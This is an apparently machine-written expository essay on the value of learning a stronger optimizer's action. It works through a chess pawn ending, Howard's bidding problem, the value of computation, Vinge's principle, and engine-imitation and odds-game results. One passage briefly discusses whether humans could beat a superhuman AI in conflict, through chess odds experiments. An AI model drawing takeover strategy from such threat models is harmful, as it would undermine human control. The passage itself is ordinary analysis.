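# The Value of Knowing What a More Powerful Optimizer Would Do in One State of the World

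## The decision, the stronger optimizer and the value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before choosing. That information is usually a fact about the world, such as tomorrow's weather or the price a competitor will charge, but it can also be what someone more capable would do in the same position. For example, a chess player may find out which move a grandmaster would make, or a patient may find out which treatment a doctor would choose for herself. The value of this kind of knowledge has no settled name, and the relevant ideas are spread across decision analysis, game theory, computer science and the study of chess.

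A small chess position contains all the parts of the problem. White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e6, Black has only a king, on e8, and it is White's turn. White has six legal moves, five with the king and one with the pawn. Moving the pawn to e7 wins, because Black's only legal reply is king to f7, and White then plays king to d7 and promotes the pawn to a queen on the next move. Each of the five king moves lets Black draw.

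The *agent* is the weaker party, which must choose a move here and may learn what the stronger party would play. The *optimizer* is the stronger party, which reaches its goals more reliably than the agent would from the same position. The *state* is the complete situation in which the agent chooses, in this case the three pieces, the side to move and the rules. The *actions* are the six available moves. *Utility* is a number for how good a result is for a given party, and chess scoring gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. An agent that is unsure where its actions lead can rank them by *expected utility*, the sum of the possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability.

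Suppose the agent playing White half remembers a lesson that pushing the pawn too early in such endings throws away the win. The lesson is correct when the kings stand where they do here but the pawn is one square further back, on e5. Pushing it to e6 then lets Black's king step to d8 and hold the draw, whereas moving White's king to e6 wins. The agent therefore assigns probability 0.3 to the pawn move being the only winning move, and 0.7 to king to d5 being the only one. Assuming correct play afterwards, the agent calculates an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 for the pawn move and 0.85 for the king move. On its own, the agent moves the king and draws.

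### The formula

Write *a* for an action, U(a) for the utility of taking it, and "signal" for whatever the agent learns before choosing. The value of the information is then

V = E[ max over a of E(U(a) | signal) ] − max over a of E[U(a)]

The last term is the expected utility of the action that looks best now. The term before it is the expected utility of waiting for the signal before acting. For each possible signal, the agent revises its expectations and takes the action that then looks best, and the outer E averages the results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each signal is.

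Suppose a motorway is equally likely to be clear, taking 30 minutes, or jammed, taking 70, and a back road always takes 45. Without a traffic report, the driver takes the back road, because the motorway averages 50 minutes. With a report, the driver takes the motorway only when it is clear, which cuts the average journey to 37.5 minutes, so the report is worth 7.5 minutes.

In the chess position, an agent that fully trusts the optimizer to name the winning move expects a utility of 1 after hearing it. The value of hearing the move is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

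The value of information has several definitions. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, an article in decision analysis, cites Robert Schlaifer's 1959 work for the version in money, Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 work for the increase in expected utility, and Ronald Howard's 1967 work for the "buying price", the most that one should pay for the information. These versions can differ when the decision-maker's attitude to risk matters. The increase in expected utility is the natural one for chess when the goal is expected score and no money changes hands.

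In his first paper on the subject (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*), Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to remove an uncertainty, and asked what a company bidding for a contract should pay. The company does not know its own cost, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. If the clairvoyant reveals the cost, expected profit rises only to 28/96. If the clairvoyant reveals the lowest rival bid, expected profit doubles to 54/96. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, yet knowing it is worth 27 times as much, because the company can use it to decide whether it wins the contract. Knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate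 values.

It follows from the formula that V is never negative, since the agent can always ignore what it hears, and that V is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever it heard. The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* gives both properties and works through a decision about an umbrella, in which knowing the weather for certain raises expected utility from 77 to 91. The difference of 14 is the most that any improvement to the existing forecast could be worth. Likewise, no hint about the six moves could be worth more than 0.15 to the chess agent, however strong its source.

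### What the information turns out to be worth

In the actual position, the pawn move wins. The agent would have scored 0.5 on its own and scores 1 after hearing the optimizer's move, so the realised gain is 0.5. If king to d5 had been the winning move, the agent would have played it anyway and gained nothing. The expected value of 0.15 is the average of these two realised gains, weighted by the agent's own probabilities (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0).

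A bystander who knows the outcome in advance would value the advice at 0.5. The bystander and the agent apply the same formula to different beliefs. The 0.5 is also the agent's *regret*, which is how far the choice it would have made without the advice falls short of the best one available. Realised gain equals regret whenever the agent follows advice that names the best action.

A realised gain can also be negative, and Howard calculated how often that happens in the bidding problem in his second paper, of 1967. Knowing the cost is worth 1/96 on average. It makes no difference to profit with probability 19/32 and leaves the company worse off with probability 7/32, which is slightly higher than the chance that it helps. For example, a company that learns its cost is 0.2 lowers its bid from 1.25 to 1.1. If the lowest rival bid is 1.2, the lower bid wins a contract that the company would otherwise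 have lost, for a profit of 0.9. If the lowest rival bid is 1.6, the company would have won either way and has given away 0.15, even though 1.1 was the right bid given what it knew.

No such losses arise when the clairvoyant reveals both numbers. The company then knows everything that affects its profit, and Howard found that its realised gain cannot be negative. Losses come from partial information that is misleading in the case at hand. An optimizer's advice can resemble either complete or partial information. Following it doesn't leave the agent worse off in any state if the optimizer's move is the best one for the agent. But if the move is only usually the best, the agent will sometimes give up a good move of its own for a worse one, even when asking was sensible.

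### Why anyone gains in a state that is fully known

The chess player can see all the pieces, and the rules are public. Together, the position and the rules determine which of the six moves wins. Yet the calculation so far has treated the player like the bidding company, as if some fact were hidden.

*Logical omniscience* is the idealisation that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. A logically omniscient agent would see at once that the pawn move wins. It would know every U(a) exactly, so both terms of the formula would equal 1 and V would be zero. The argument does not depend on chess or on the optimizer's strength. If an agent knows the full state and all its consequences, the optimizer's action cannot change its estimate of any U(a), and so cannot change its choice.

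Taken literally, the theory implies that nobody should ever pay for a chess coach's opinion of a position. We can avoid this conclusion by dropping the idealisation. The agent with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 can see the whole board but has not looked three half-moves ahead. It is hard to describe such an agent in ordinary probability theory, because the rules of chess and the position entail that the pawn move wins, and a coherent reasoner must give probability 1 to whatever its knowledge entails.

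The British statistician I. J. Good allowed for agents of this kind with what he called *dynamic probabilities*, which change through thinking alone, with no new observation. Before multiplying two long numbers, a person may reasonably give one chance in ten that the middle digit of the product is a 7. After the multiplication, the probability is 1 or 0. Likewise, in the chess position, the agent's probability for the pawn move rises from 0.3 to 1 once it has followed the line to the new queen. The probability also rises to 1 if a trusted optimizer names the move, which spares the agent the calculation.

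If thinking changes probabilities, it too has a value of information. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces that idea to two works of 1968. In one, Good proposed choosing which lines to search in chess by how much the search was expected to improve the move. (Good later used the name "Type II rationality" for an agent that decides optimally how much to think before acting.) In the other, James Matheson took the idea from Howard's theory and applied it to Howard's own bidding problem, with the profits now in millions of dollars. Matheson compared acting at once with first learning more about the company's cost by building a prototype to find the exact figure, commissioning a complete analysis, or drawing a few random samples from a model of the cost.

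| Procedure | Expected profit | Price of the procedure | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid at once | $281,250 | $0 | $281,250 |
| Build a prototype | $291,667 | $20,000 | $271,667 |
| Complete analysis | $284,722 | $3,000 | $281,722 |
| Three random samples | $283,520 | $1,450 | $282,070 |

The prototype gives the best information but the worst net result, because it costs about twice the value it adds. Three samples give the best net result of anything Matheson tried, and about 15 samples would capture 99% of the value that the complete analysis adds. Matheson's "analysis" could include collecting data and consulting experts, but the accounting would be the same for pure thought. In either case, a procedure's net value is the improvement its result makes to the decision, minus its cost.

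Hay and colleagues later generalized this in a model that fits the chess agent exactly. The agent treats the utilities of its available actions as random variables, even where logic has already fixed them. Each computation is another random variable, correlated with the utilities, that the agent can observe at a cost. Learning the optimizer's action counts as one such observation. Hay and colleagues also prove that an optimal agent performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. At a cost of 0.01 a step, the agent in the pawn ending should expect to take at most 15 steps. The limit holds only on average. In one of their examples, an optimal agent can keep computing for any length of time, even well after the total cost exceeds what the decision was worth, though the probability of this is small and shrinks rapidly as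 the time grows.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built an Othello program based on the value of computation. Their paper, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), derives a formula for the expected value of a single step of search in a game, assuming that the player moves as soon as the step is complete. The program soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions in the same way, and it examined far fewer positions. The paper also shows that the assumption fails in general.

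The pawn ending shows how judging computation one step at a time can fail. An agent that looks one half-move past the pawn's advance sees only that Black must reply king to f7. If that cannot raise its probability for the pawn move above one half, it will still move the king, and the formula gives the step a value of zero. The next step would change the agent's choice, because it shows White's king on d7 and the pawn about to become a queen. But an agent that values each step separately would never take the first one. Learning the optimizer's move gives the agent the result of the whole chain at once, so it can be worth 0.15 even when the first step alone is worth nothing.

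The same reasoning limits how much the agent should give up for advice. If it could find the winning move itself with 0.02 worth of effort, it should give up no more than 0.02 for the optimizer's answer, even though V is 0.15. The answer is worth the full V to an agent that would otherwise have moved without further thought.

People seem to have some sense of these values. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 12 million online games, using the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much better a move becomes when the program searches 15 levels deep instead of one. Players spent longer on positions where the difference was larger, and stronger players showed this tendency more. The deep search is a stronger optimizer than the shallow one, so the study comes close to measuring what a weaker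 optimizer would gain in each position by copying a stronger one. However, Russek and colleagues rely on the measure only in aggregate, not to judge any particular position.

### What "more powerful" can mean

An optimizer that is stronger than the agent on average over many states may still be weaker in the state at hand. Suppose the optimizer finds the best move in 95 out of 100 positions and the agent in 70. The agent may find the best move in two of the five positions that the optimizer misses, and it would lose by copying the optimizer in those two. The agent needs to know whether the optimizer is stronger in the current state, but it usually has evidence only about the average, from the optimizer's past results.

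In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a measure of optimization that applies to single outcomes. It is based on the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the optimizer's preferences, as the one it achieved. That share is expressed in bits, the number of times one must halve the whole to reach it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good. The best outcome would score 3 bits.

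The number of bits of optimization depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the optimizer. Someone who picks at random among the six moves in the pawn ending finds the winning one a sixth of the time, so against that baseline the pawn move counts as about 2.6 bits. Against a baseline of club players, nine in ten of whom might find it, the same move counts as about 0.15 bits. Yudkowsky acknowledges that human observers give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even though a chimpanzee might never find it. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that fixing the right baseline is nearly the whole problem, since the baseline determines which goals count as hard and which as easy.

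The measure has a more basic fault for working out what advice is worth: it uses only the order of the outcomes. If a state has eight possible results, and the optimizer would reach the best and the agent the second best, the optimizer is ahead by one bit. Its advice is worth half a point if those results are a win and a draw, but almost nothing if they are a quick win and a slow win. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by using the sizes of the utilities, each measured from the worst possible outcome. The fix fails because adding a bad enough outcome, even one with no chance of happening, can push the score of any real achievement arbitrarily close to zero.

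Chess players use a cruder measure that works well for its purpose. A player's *expected score* is the average result on the scale from 0 to 1, with draws counting 0.5. The rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo predicts it from the difference *d* between the player's rating and the opponent's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives about 0.64, 200 points about 0.76, and 400 points about 0.91. The expected score does not separate wins from draws, so 0.76 over a hundred games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

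Elo ratings come from results over many games, so they measure average strength. In the pawn ending, a player rated 400 points above another has no better move to offer if both know that the pawn should advance. In a tangled middlegame, a lead of 50 points might decide the game. The Elo formula gives the likely score of a game from the two ratings alone, so it doesn't account for these differences between positions.

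## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks how anyone can know the result of a process while knowing so little about its steps. He imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for the title. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. He can only guess either player's next move by looking for the best move himself, so his guesses for the two would match in every position. He then asks what he should expect to see if Kasparov is the better player.

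He expects the game to end in one of the positions that count as a win for Kasparov. He can't tell which of the vast number of such positions will arise, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would still prove him wrong. The more probability he puts on a win for Kasparov, the better a player he takes Kasparov to be.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. At each junction he doesn't know whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took entirely different roads.

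Most predictions work differently. To predict where the planets will be, we can start from where they are now and calculate forward. Some problems have a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, we know it will show heads after 100 minutes because 100 is even, without working through each turn. But the same rule also gives the answer for minute 37, whereas Yudkowsky can't use his reasons for expecting to reach the airport to predict which way his friend will turn at the third junction. He expects to arrive because his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. If any of these is false, he no longer has good reason to expect to arrive.

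### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

*Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident of the result. A thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, shows how odd this is. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human opponent writes down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue is a program that picks its moves at random using those probabilities. In every position, the human has the same beliefs about the next move whichever machine is playing, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

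A surprising move also means something different depending on which program plays it. If Deep Blue plays a move to which the human gave a 1% chance, the human should worry, because Deep Blue's search ranked it above all the moves that looked better to the human. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it was drawn at random and is probably bad. RandomBlue is even weaker than the person who wrote down the probabilities, because that person would always play the move that looked best, and RandomBlue often plays something else.

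A logically omniscient opponent could not hold this combination of beliefs. Suppose Black must get through ten difficult positions in a row, each with two plausible moves, one that holds and one that loses. The human can't tell which is which and gives each move a probability of 0.5. Only one of the 1,024 possible sequences survives. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin each time, so it survives with probability 1/1,024, but the human thinks Deep Blue will almost certainly survive. A logically omniscient opponent would know which sequence survives. If it gave each move in that sequence a probability of 0.5, it would have to give the whole sequence a probability of 1/1,024, whoever was playing. It could therefore expect Deep Blue to survive only if it expected those ten moves.

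The human avoids the contradiction because they don't know which sequence survives. As in the model of Hay and colleagues, we can treat the quality of each move as uncertain even though the rules already determine it. The human then also believes that Deep Blue will choose whichever move holds, and that RandomBlue's choice is unrelated to which one does. The probabilities for the moves don't include this belief.

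### Vinge's principle

If the human could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, the human could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general version, that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones where perfect play is out of reach. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of inventing characters smarter than their author. The principle implies that the programmers of a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its moves unaided.

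The condition about perfect play matters because, in the pawn ending, anyone who has worked out the winning line knows both what a grandmaster would play and how the game would end.

A reader of Arbital objected that a person could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by doing all its calculations on paper, though the reader granted that this would take too long to be feasible. But someone who finished the calculations could also play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they gave, so the link between predicting and playing still holds. The principle applies to a weaker player who has only their own skill and a normal amount of time.

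### Many bits about the moves, few about the result

Uncertainty about a set of possibilities can be measured in bits by multiplying each probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*) and adding the results. In chess, White has 20 legal first moves. An observer who considers them equally likely has log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of uncertainty about which one the optimizer will play.

If the optimizer's rating is 800 points above its opponent's, its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99. If we ignore draws, that is a 99% chance of winning, and the uncertainty about the result is about 0.08 bits. It would be that small even if we had 173 bits of uncertainty about the moves, as we would for forty moves with 20 equally likely options each.

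An observer who gives the result a probability of 0.99 has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it, so learning the next move can't remove more than that on average. A move that looks like a blunder might still shake the observer's confidence. But a coherent observer's possible forecasts after hearing the move have to average 0.99, so the observer can expect the move to cut the forecast to 0.5 or lower at most one time in 50.

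Larger rating gaps make the result even more certain. *PAWN* (2026), a study of the value of chess pieces, compares the original Stockfish, rated an estimated 2747, with Stockfish 18, rated 3692. In 100 games, the old version would be expected to win none and, by the Elo formula, to score about 0.4 points.

Learning the optimizer's move can completely change what the agent should do, even when it hardly changes the agent's forecast of the result. In the pawn ending, the agent was sure that White had a winning move but not which one it was. If it trusts the optimizer to find that move, it is already certain that the optimizer would win. Its probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 still leave it with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about which move the optimizer would make. When it learns that the optimizer would push the pawn, its forecast of the optimizer's result stays at 1, but its own choice switches from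 the king move to the pawn move. A spectator deciding whether to bet on the optimizer needs only the forecast, so learning the move is worth nothing to the spectator.

### Networks that predict an engine's choices

Vinge's principle implies that a weaker player's predictions must fail somewhere, but not how often. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence. The researchers had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position from 10 million online games, then trained neural networks to predict these estimates. To play, a network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without searching ahead. The team counted how often that was also Stockfish's choice in positions from other games, and ran a tournament to measure strength. Their version of Stockfish, which spent a twentieth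 of a second on each legal move, had a tournament rating of 2706. The last column below follows from the ratings and the Elo formula.

| Size of network | Same move as Stockfish | Tournament rating | Expected score against Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 64.2% | 2007 | 0.02 |
| 136 million parameters | 68.5% | 2224 | 0.06 |
| 270 million parameters | 69.4% | 2299 | 0.09 |

Consistent with this principle, networks that predict Stockfish better also play better, and none of them predicts all its moves or plays as well as it does. The largest network picks the same move as Stockfish about seven times in ten, but would score only about nine points in 100 games against it. If each agreement were independent, the network would match Stockfish for 40 moves in a row about once in two million attempts.

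Even so, a weaker player can know a lot about a stronger one's moves. An observer who assigns 69.4% probability to one of 20 moves and divides the rest evenly has about 2.2 bits of uncertainty, roughly half of the 4.3 bits if all 20 moves were equally likely.

A weaker player can choose a different move from a stronger one without making a mistake. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained networks to imitate another engine, Leela Chess Zero, and note that the highest possible agreement is well below 100%, because many positions have several best moves and Leela's training games include some randomness. Their best network reached 2374 with a single evaluation per turn and 2466 when it compared the positions after every legal move, on a scale that fixes the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues at 2299.

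Monroe and colleagues also trained a network to predict human players' moves in online blitz games. It was right 57.1% of the time, a record for the task but well below the 69.4% for Stockfish, which plays far better than the humans did. The comparison is loose because the test on humans left out the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorize, while the test on Stockfish included openings. Still, it gives a reason not to treat unpredictability as a sign of strength, since people are hard to predict partly because they make mistakes, and RandomBlue is hard to predict because it draws its moves at random.

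A player can also choose well in each position and still get a poor result. Ruoss and colleagues found that their networks sometimes failed to finish off games they were winning easily. When several moves all had a predicted winning chance near 100%, the network could switch between winning plans at every turn, and the game could end in a draw or even a loss. To prevent this, the team let Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

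Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) found a similar gap in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, where they gave one of the Chessformer networks further training. A version trained only on puzzles improved more at solving tactical problems than any other version in the study, but lost about 260 rating points in play. Accuracy in positions with one clear solution is therefore an unreliable guide to results over whole games.

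The rating used in a forecast also depends on the opponents. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the network from the 2024 study is rated 2895 against humans on the website Lichess and 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: humans resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, human and computer players on Lichess seldom meet, and computers punish tactical mistakes more severely. An 800-point lead implies an expected score of 0.99 only if both ratings come from the same pool of players.

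### When the result stops being predictable

The Elo formula also assumes that the game starts from the normal position. Players of very different strength often make the result less predictable by playing at *odds*, where the stronger player starts with a piece missing. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried this against Stockfish 14. On the scale of the international chess federation, FIDE, titotal was rated about 1100 and Stockfish an estimated 3549. Those ratings give titotal about one chance in 1.3 million from the normal position.

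When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish lost two games out of four. When it was missing a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. When it was missing only a knight, Stockfish won every time. The samples are small, but the results range from near-certain victory to near-certain defeat against the same opponent.

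titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three, queen odds leave the sides at 39 points to 30. Once all the bishops and knights have gone, the score is 27 to 18, so the lead has grown from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. This takes some skill. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who puts the value of an extra knight at around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, but perhaps 50 when the players are average eight-year-olds, who soon lose pieces anyway.

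The experiment responded to an argument about conflict between humans and a superhuman AI: the details don't matter because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. It shows that this argument fails for chess at queen odds against Stockfish. However, Stockfish searches for the best move against the best replies, and a side without its queen loses to those replies whatever it plays. The search therefore does little to favor moves that a human might answer badly.

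Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, has versions tuned for odds games. A player rated about 2100 on Lichess commented on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the LessWrong copy of titotal's post. The player beat Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first attempt, but described losing badly to LeelaQueenOdds, which starts without its queen.

Tests in Joshi's *Search-contempt* (2025) show why the difference between the engines matters. The table gives the percentage of games Leela won at queen odds against a fixed opponent when it used the standard search and when it used Joshi's modified search.

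| Positions searched per move | Standard search | Modified search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the standard search, going from 800 positions to 20,000 made Leela worse. A deeper search finds better replies for the opponent, including many that the real opponent would miss. After a set number of visits to a position, Joshi's version stops improving the opponent's replies and samples them in fixed proportions that still include mistakes. More searching then helps Leela's side without strengthening the imagined opponent.

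The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that, when giving odds, Leela has much more to gain from keeping the position tense than from playing the objectively best moves, and that it will often give up a couple of extra pawns to do so.

These versions have made some very large handicaps playable. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports that Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two according to The Spectator, lost blitz matches by 14 to 2 at knight odds and 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. An earlier match at queen odds, played in the faster format of bullet chess, was a draw. In March 2026, the project announced in *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* that it had offered $300 to the first titled player with a blitz rating above 2500 who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight.

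Slower games favour the humans. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match in which players with an average rating of 2166 had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321. Against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly in games of three minutes a side, its performance rating at the same odds was 2909. The post's writer, who ran the engine on home computers for the match, estimates that in slow chess Leela would break even against players rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

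A forecaster who knew only that record of 18, 8 and 5 would have about 1.4 bits of uncertainty about the next result, close to the maximum of 1.6 for three outcomes. Leela is still much stronger than its opponents, but knowing that is no longer enough to predict who will win. The result also depends on the starting position, the time available and how well the engine's search allows for the opponent's mistakes.

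### Is this more than a pinball falling?

We can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps even when no intelligence is involved. Nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, yet everyone knows that it will end up in the hole at the bottom. But this prediction still depends on how the ball behaves at each step. It tends to move down wherever it is, and someone who knew the probabilities for each bounce could work out the ending from them. In chess, as RandomBlue shows, probabilities for each move are not enough. The ball also can't adapt. If someone walls off the hole, it comes to rest elsewhere, whereas a driver who meets a closed road finds another route.

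A thermostat is a harder case, because it does adapt. If it is set to 20°C, an observer who knows nothing about the weather can predict that the room will stay near that temperature, but not when the heating will come on. So predictable results and unpredictable actions don't require intelligence, only a system that adjusts its actions to reach a target. But the thermostat's observer is missing only the current temperature and can predict its next action after reading the thermometer, whereas most people can't predict Kasparov's next move even when they can see the whole board.

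A broader objection is that "intelligence" explains nothing. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, the forum writer XiXiDu suggests replacing the word with "magic" in sentences about what a superhuman AI would do, and argues that the sentences convey just as much. A commenter replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start or a lazy rival, even though it leaves out the cheetah's muscles. Similarly, attributing a general's victories to intelligence rules out a larger army, better weapons and luck.

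A second commenter doubted that luck is so easy to rule out. One in sixteen generals with no special ability would win four evenly matched battles in a row. Suppose we start out thinking a general is equally likely to be one who always wins or one whose battles are coin tosses. Four wins raise the probability that he always wins to 16/17, or 94%. But if only one general in 100 always wins, four wins raise it to just 14%. The objection therefore has some force against claims about an optimizer with few results, but little against "Kasparov is the better player", because he has played many rated games and the claim makes a definite prediction about the next one.

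The remaining objection is that this kind of agency depends on the observer. Suppose Bob expects everything Alice does to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of, a relation known as instrumental efficiency. He can't predict her actions, so he understands her mainly through what she wants. If she is after cheese and turns left, he infers that there is probably cheese on the left. From his point of view, Alice has what some writers call *Vingean agency*. If Bob learned more and thought faster until he could calculate each of her steps, her goals would no longer help him predict anything, and her Vingean agency would disappear even though nothing about her had changed. The standard theorems that represent a rational agent as maximizing expected utility take this second point of view, since they assume complete knowledge of the agent's choices.

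One answer is that every useful summary becomes unnecessary to someone who can calculate all the details. A person who could track each molecule of air would not need the concept of density to predict that a helium balloon will rise, but the balloon is still less dense than the air around it. Still, a summary's usefulness does depend on the observer, and so does the value of information. If Bob can already calculate what Alice will do, hearing it from her is worth nothing to him, however good her choice is.

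## What the action is worth when both want the same thing

An optimizer's action is easiest to value when the agent and the optimizer want the same thing. Suppose they assign the same utility to every result, the optimizer always finds the best action available, and this one choice determines the result. The agent then has no reason to doubt that the action is best, and no later choice can lose its benefit.

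On hearing the optimizer's action, the agent learns that no other action has a higher utility in this state. It may not learn what any of the actions is worth, but it can't do better than to copy. Its utility is then the highest U(a) in the actual state, and before hearing the answer it expects the average of that figure over everything it considers possible. The value of the answer is therefore

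V = E[ max over a of U(a) ] − max over a of E[U(a)]

Both terms contain an average and a maximum, but in opposite orders. An agent that has the answer can take the best action in each possible case, while an agent that lacks it must take the single action with the best average.

Suppose the agent has three moves. Move A is worth 0.6 for certain. Moves B and C each either win, which is worth 1, or lose, which is worth 0. B wins with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2, independently. As in the pawn ending, the position already determines whether B and C win, and the probabilities describe only what the agent doesn't know. On its own, the agent plays A and gets 0.6.

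The optimizer plays A only if B and C both lose, and otherwise plays a winning move. If both win, suppose it plays B.

| B | C | Probability | Optimizer's move | Realised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loses | loses | 0.56 | A | 0 |
| wins | loses | 0.24 | B | 0.4 |
| loses | wins | 0.14 | C | 0.4 |
| wins | wins | 0.06 | B | 0.4 |

An agent that hears the optimizer's move expects 0.56 × 0.6 + 0.44 × 1 = 0.776, so the answer is worth 0.176. All of that comes from the 44% of cases in which the answer is not A, because the agent would have played A anyway.

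### Regret, and what the agent doesn't need to know

The optimizer always names the best move, so the realised gains in the last column equal the agent's regret, as in the pawn ending. The value of the answer is therefore the average regret.

Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, call the same quantity the "opportunity benefit". In their example, a decision-maker is considering a policy to halve air pollution from transport and will adopt it only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year, a threshold that represents the policy's costs. The model's estimate is 375, with a 95% range of 118 to 806, so the decision-maker would reject the policy. Learning that the true figure is 300 would not change that decision, but learning that it is 700 would reverse it, for a gain equivalent to preventing 200 strokes a year. To find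 the value of perfect information, one can draw many plausible sets of model inputs, calculate the gain for each and take the average.

An agent with perfect information, meaning it knows what every option is worth, would also pick the best option in every case, so it would also expect 0.776 in the three-move example. For this decision, learning the optimizer's move is therefore worth exactly as much as learning the value of all three moves, even though it conveys less information. The agent starts with 1.60 bits of uncertainty about the results of B and C, but only 1.39 bits about which move the optimizer will play. The figures differ because an agent that hears "B" still doesn't know whether C would have won too, but it doesn't need to know that to choose the best move.

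Some other decision might depend on which moves would win. Suppose the agent can also make a side bet that pays 0.1 if C would win and loses 0.1 if C would lose. An agent that knows every move's result bets whenever C would win, which is worth 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. An agent that knows only the optimizer's move bets when it hears "C", which is worth 0.014. When it hears "B", C still has a 0.2 chance of winning too, so the agent declines the bet and sometimes misses a profit.

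A partial answer can be worth much less. Suppose the agent learns only whether the optimizer would play A. If the answer is no, B's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68, which is better than the 0.6 from A, so the agent plays B. Averaged over both possible answers, its expected payoff is 0.636, a gain of 0.036. But with probability 0.14, C was the winning move, so B loses and the agent ends up 0.6 worse off than if it had never asked. The full answer would remove this risk.

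### Predictable and unpredictable answers

An answer that the agent can predict with certainty is worth nothing, even if the agent is very unsure how well it will do. If B and C are certain to lose and A is worth either 0.5 or 0.9, the agent already knows to choose A, although it doesn't know which value it will get.

An unpredictable answer can be worthless. A machine that picks at random among the three moves leaves the agent with 1.58 bits of uncertainty about its choice, more than the 1.39 bits for the optimizer, but hearing that choice is worth nothing because it doesn't depend on which moves win. The same can be true of a perfect optimizer's answer. If the agent knows that B and C both win, and the optimizer tosses a coin between them, the answer carries one bit, but the agent would have won without it. In the main example, if the optimizer tossed a coin whenever B and C both won, instead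 of always playing B, the uncertainty about its move would rise to 1.41 bits and the value of hearing it would stay at 0.176.

Knowing the optimizer's action is worth something only when it might differ from the agent's own choice and the difference matters. Its value is the probability of disagreement multiplied by the average regret when they disagree, which in the example is 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.176. Since regret can't exceed the range of utilities, the value is at most the probability of disagreement times that range. This ceiling is 0.44 in the example, well above the actual value because the agent's safe move already secures 0.6.

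The ceiling is useful when the agent knows how often it agrees with the optimizer but not how much it loses when they disagree. The largest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues chose a different move from Stockfish in 30.6% of positions. Learning Stockfish's move therefore can't have been worth more than 0.306 points per position on average, and was probably worth much less, since many positions have several good moves. But when the stakes are high, even rare disagreements can justify asking. A patient who is 99% sure that a doctor would approve of a combination of drugs can still gain a great deal from asking if the remaining 1% is the chance of a fatal interaction.

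### Why a bit has no fixed price

The three-move example shows that a bit of information about the optimizer's move has no fixed value in utility.

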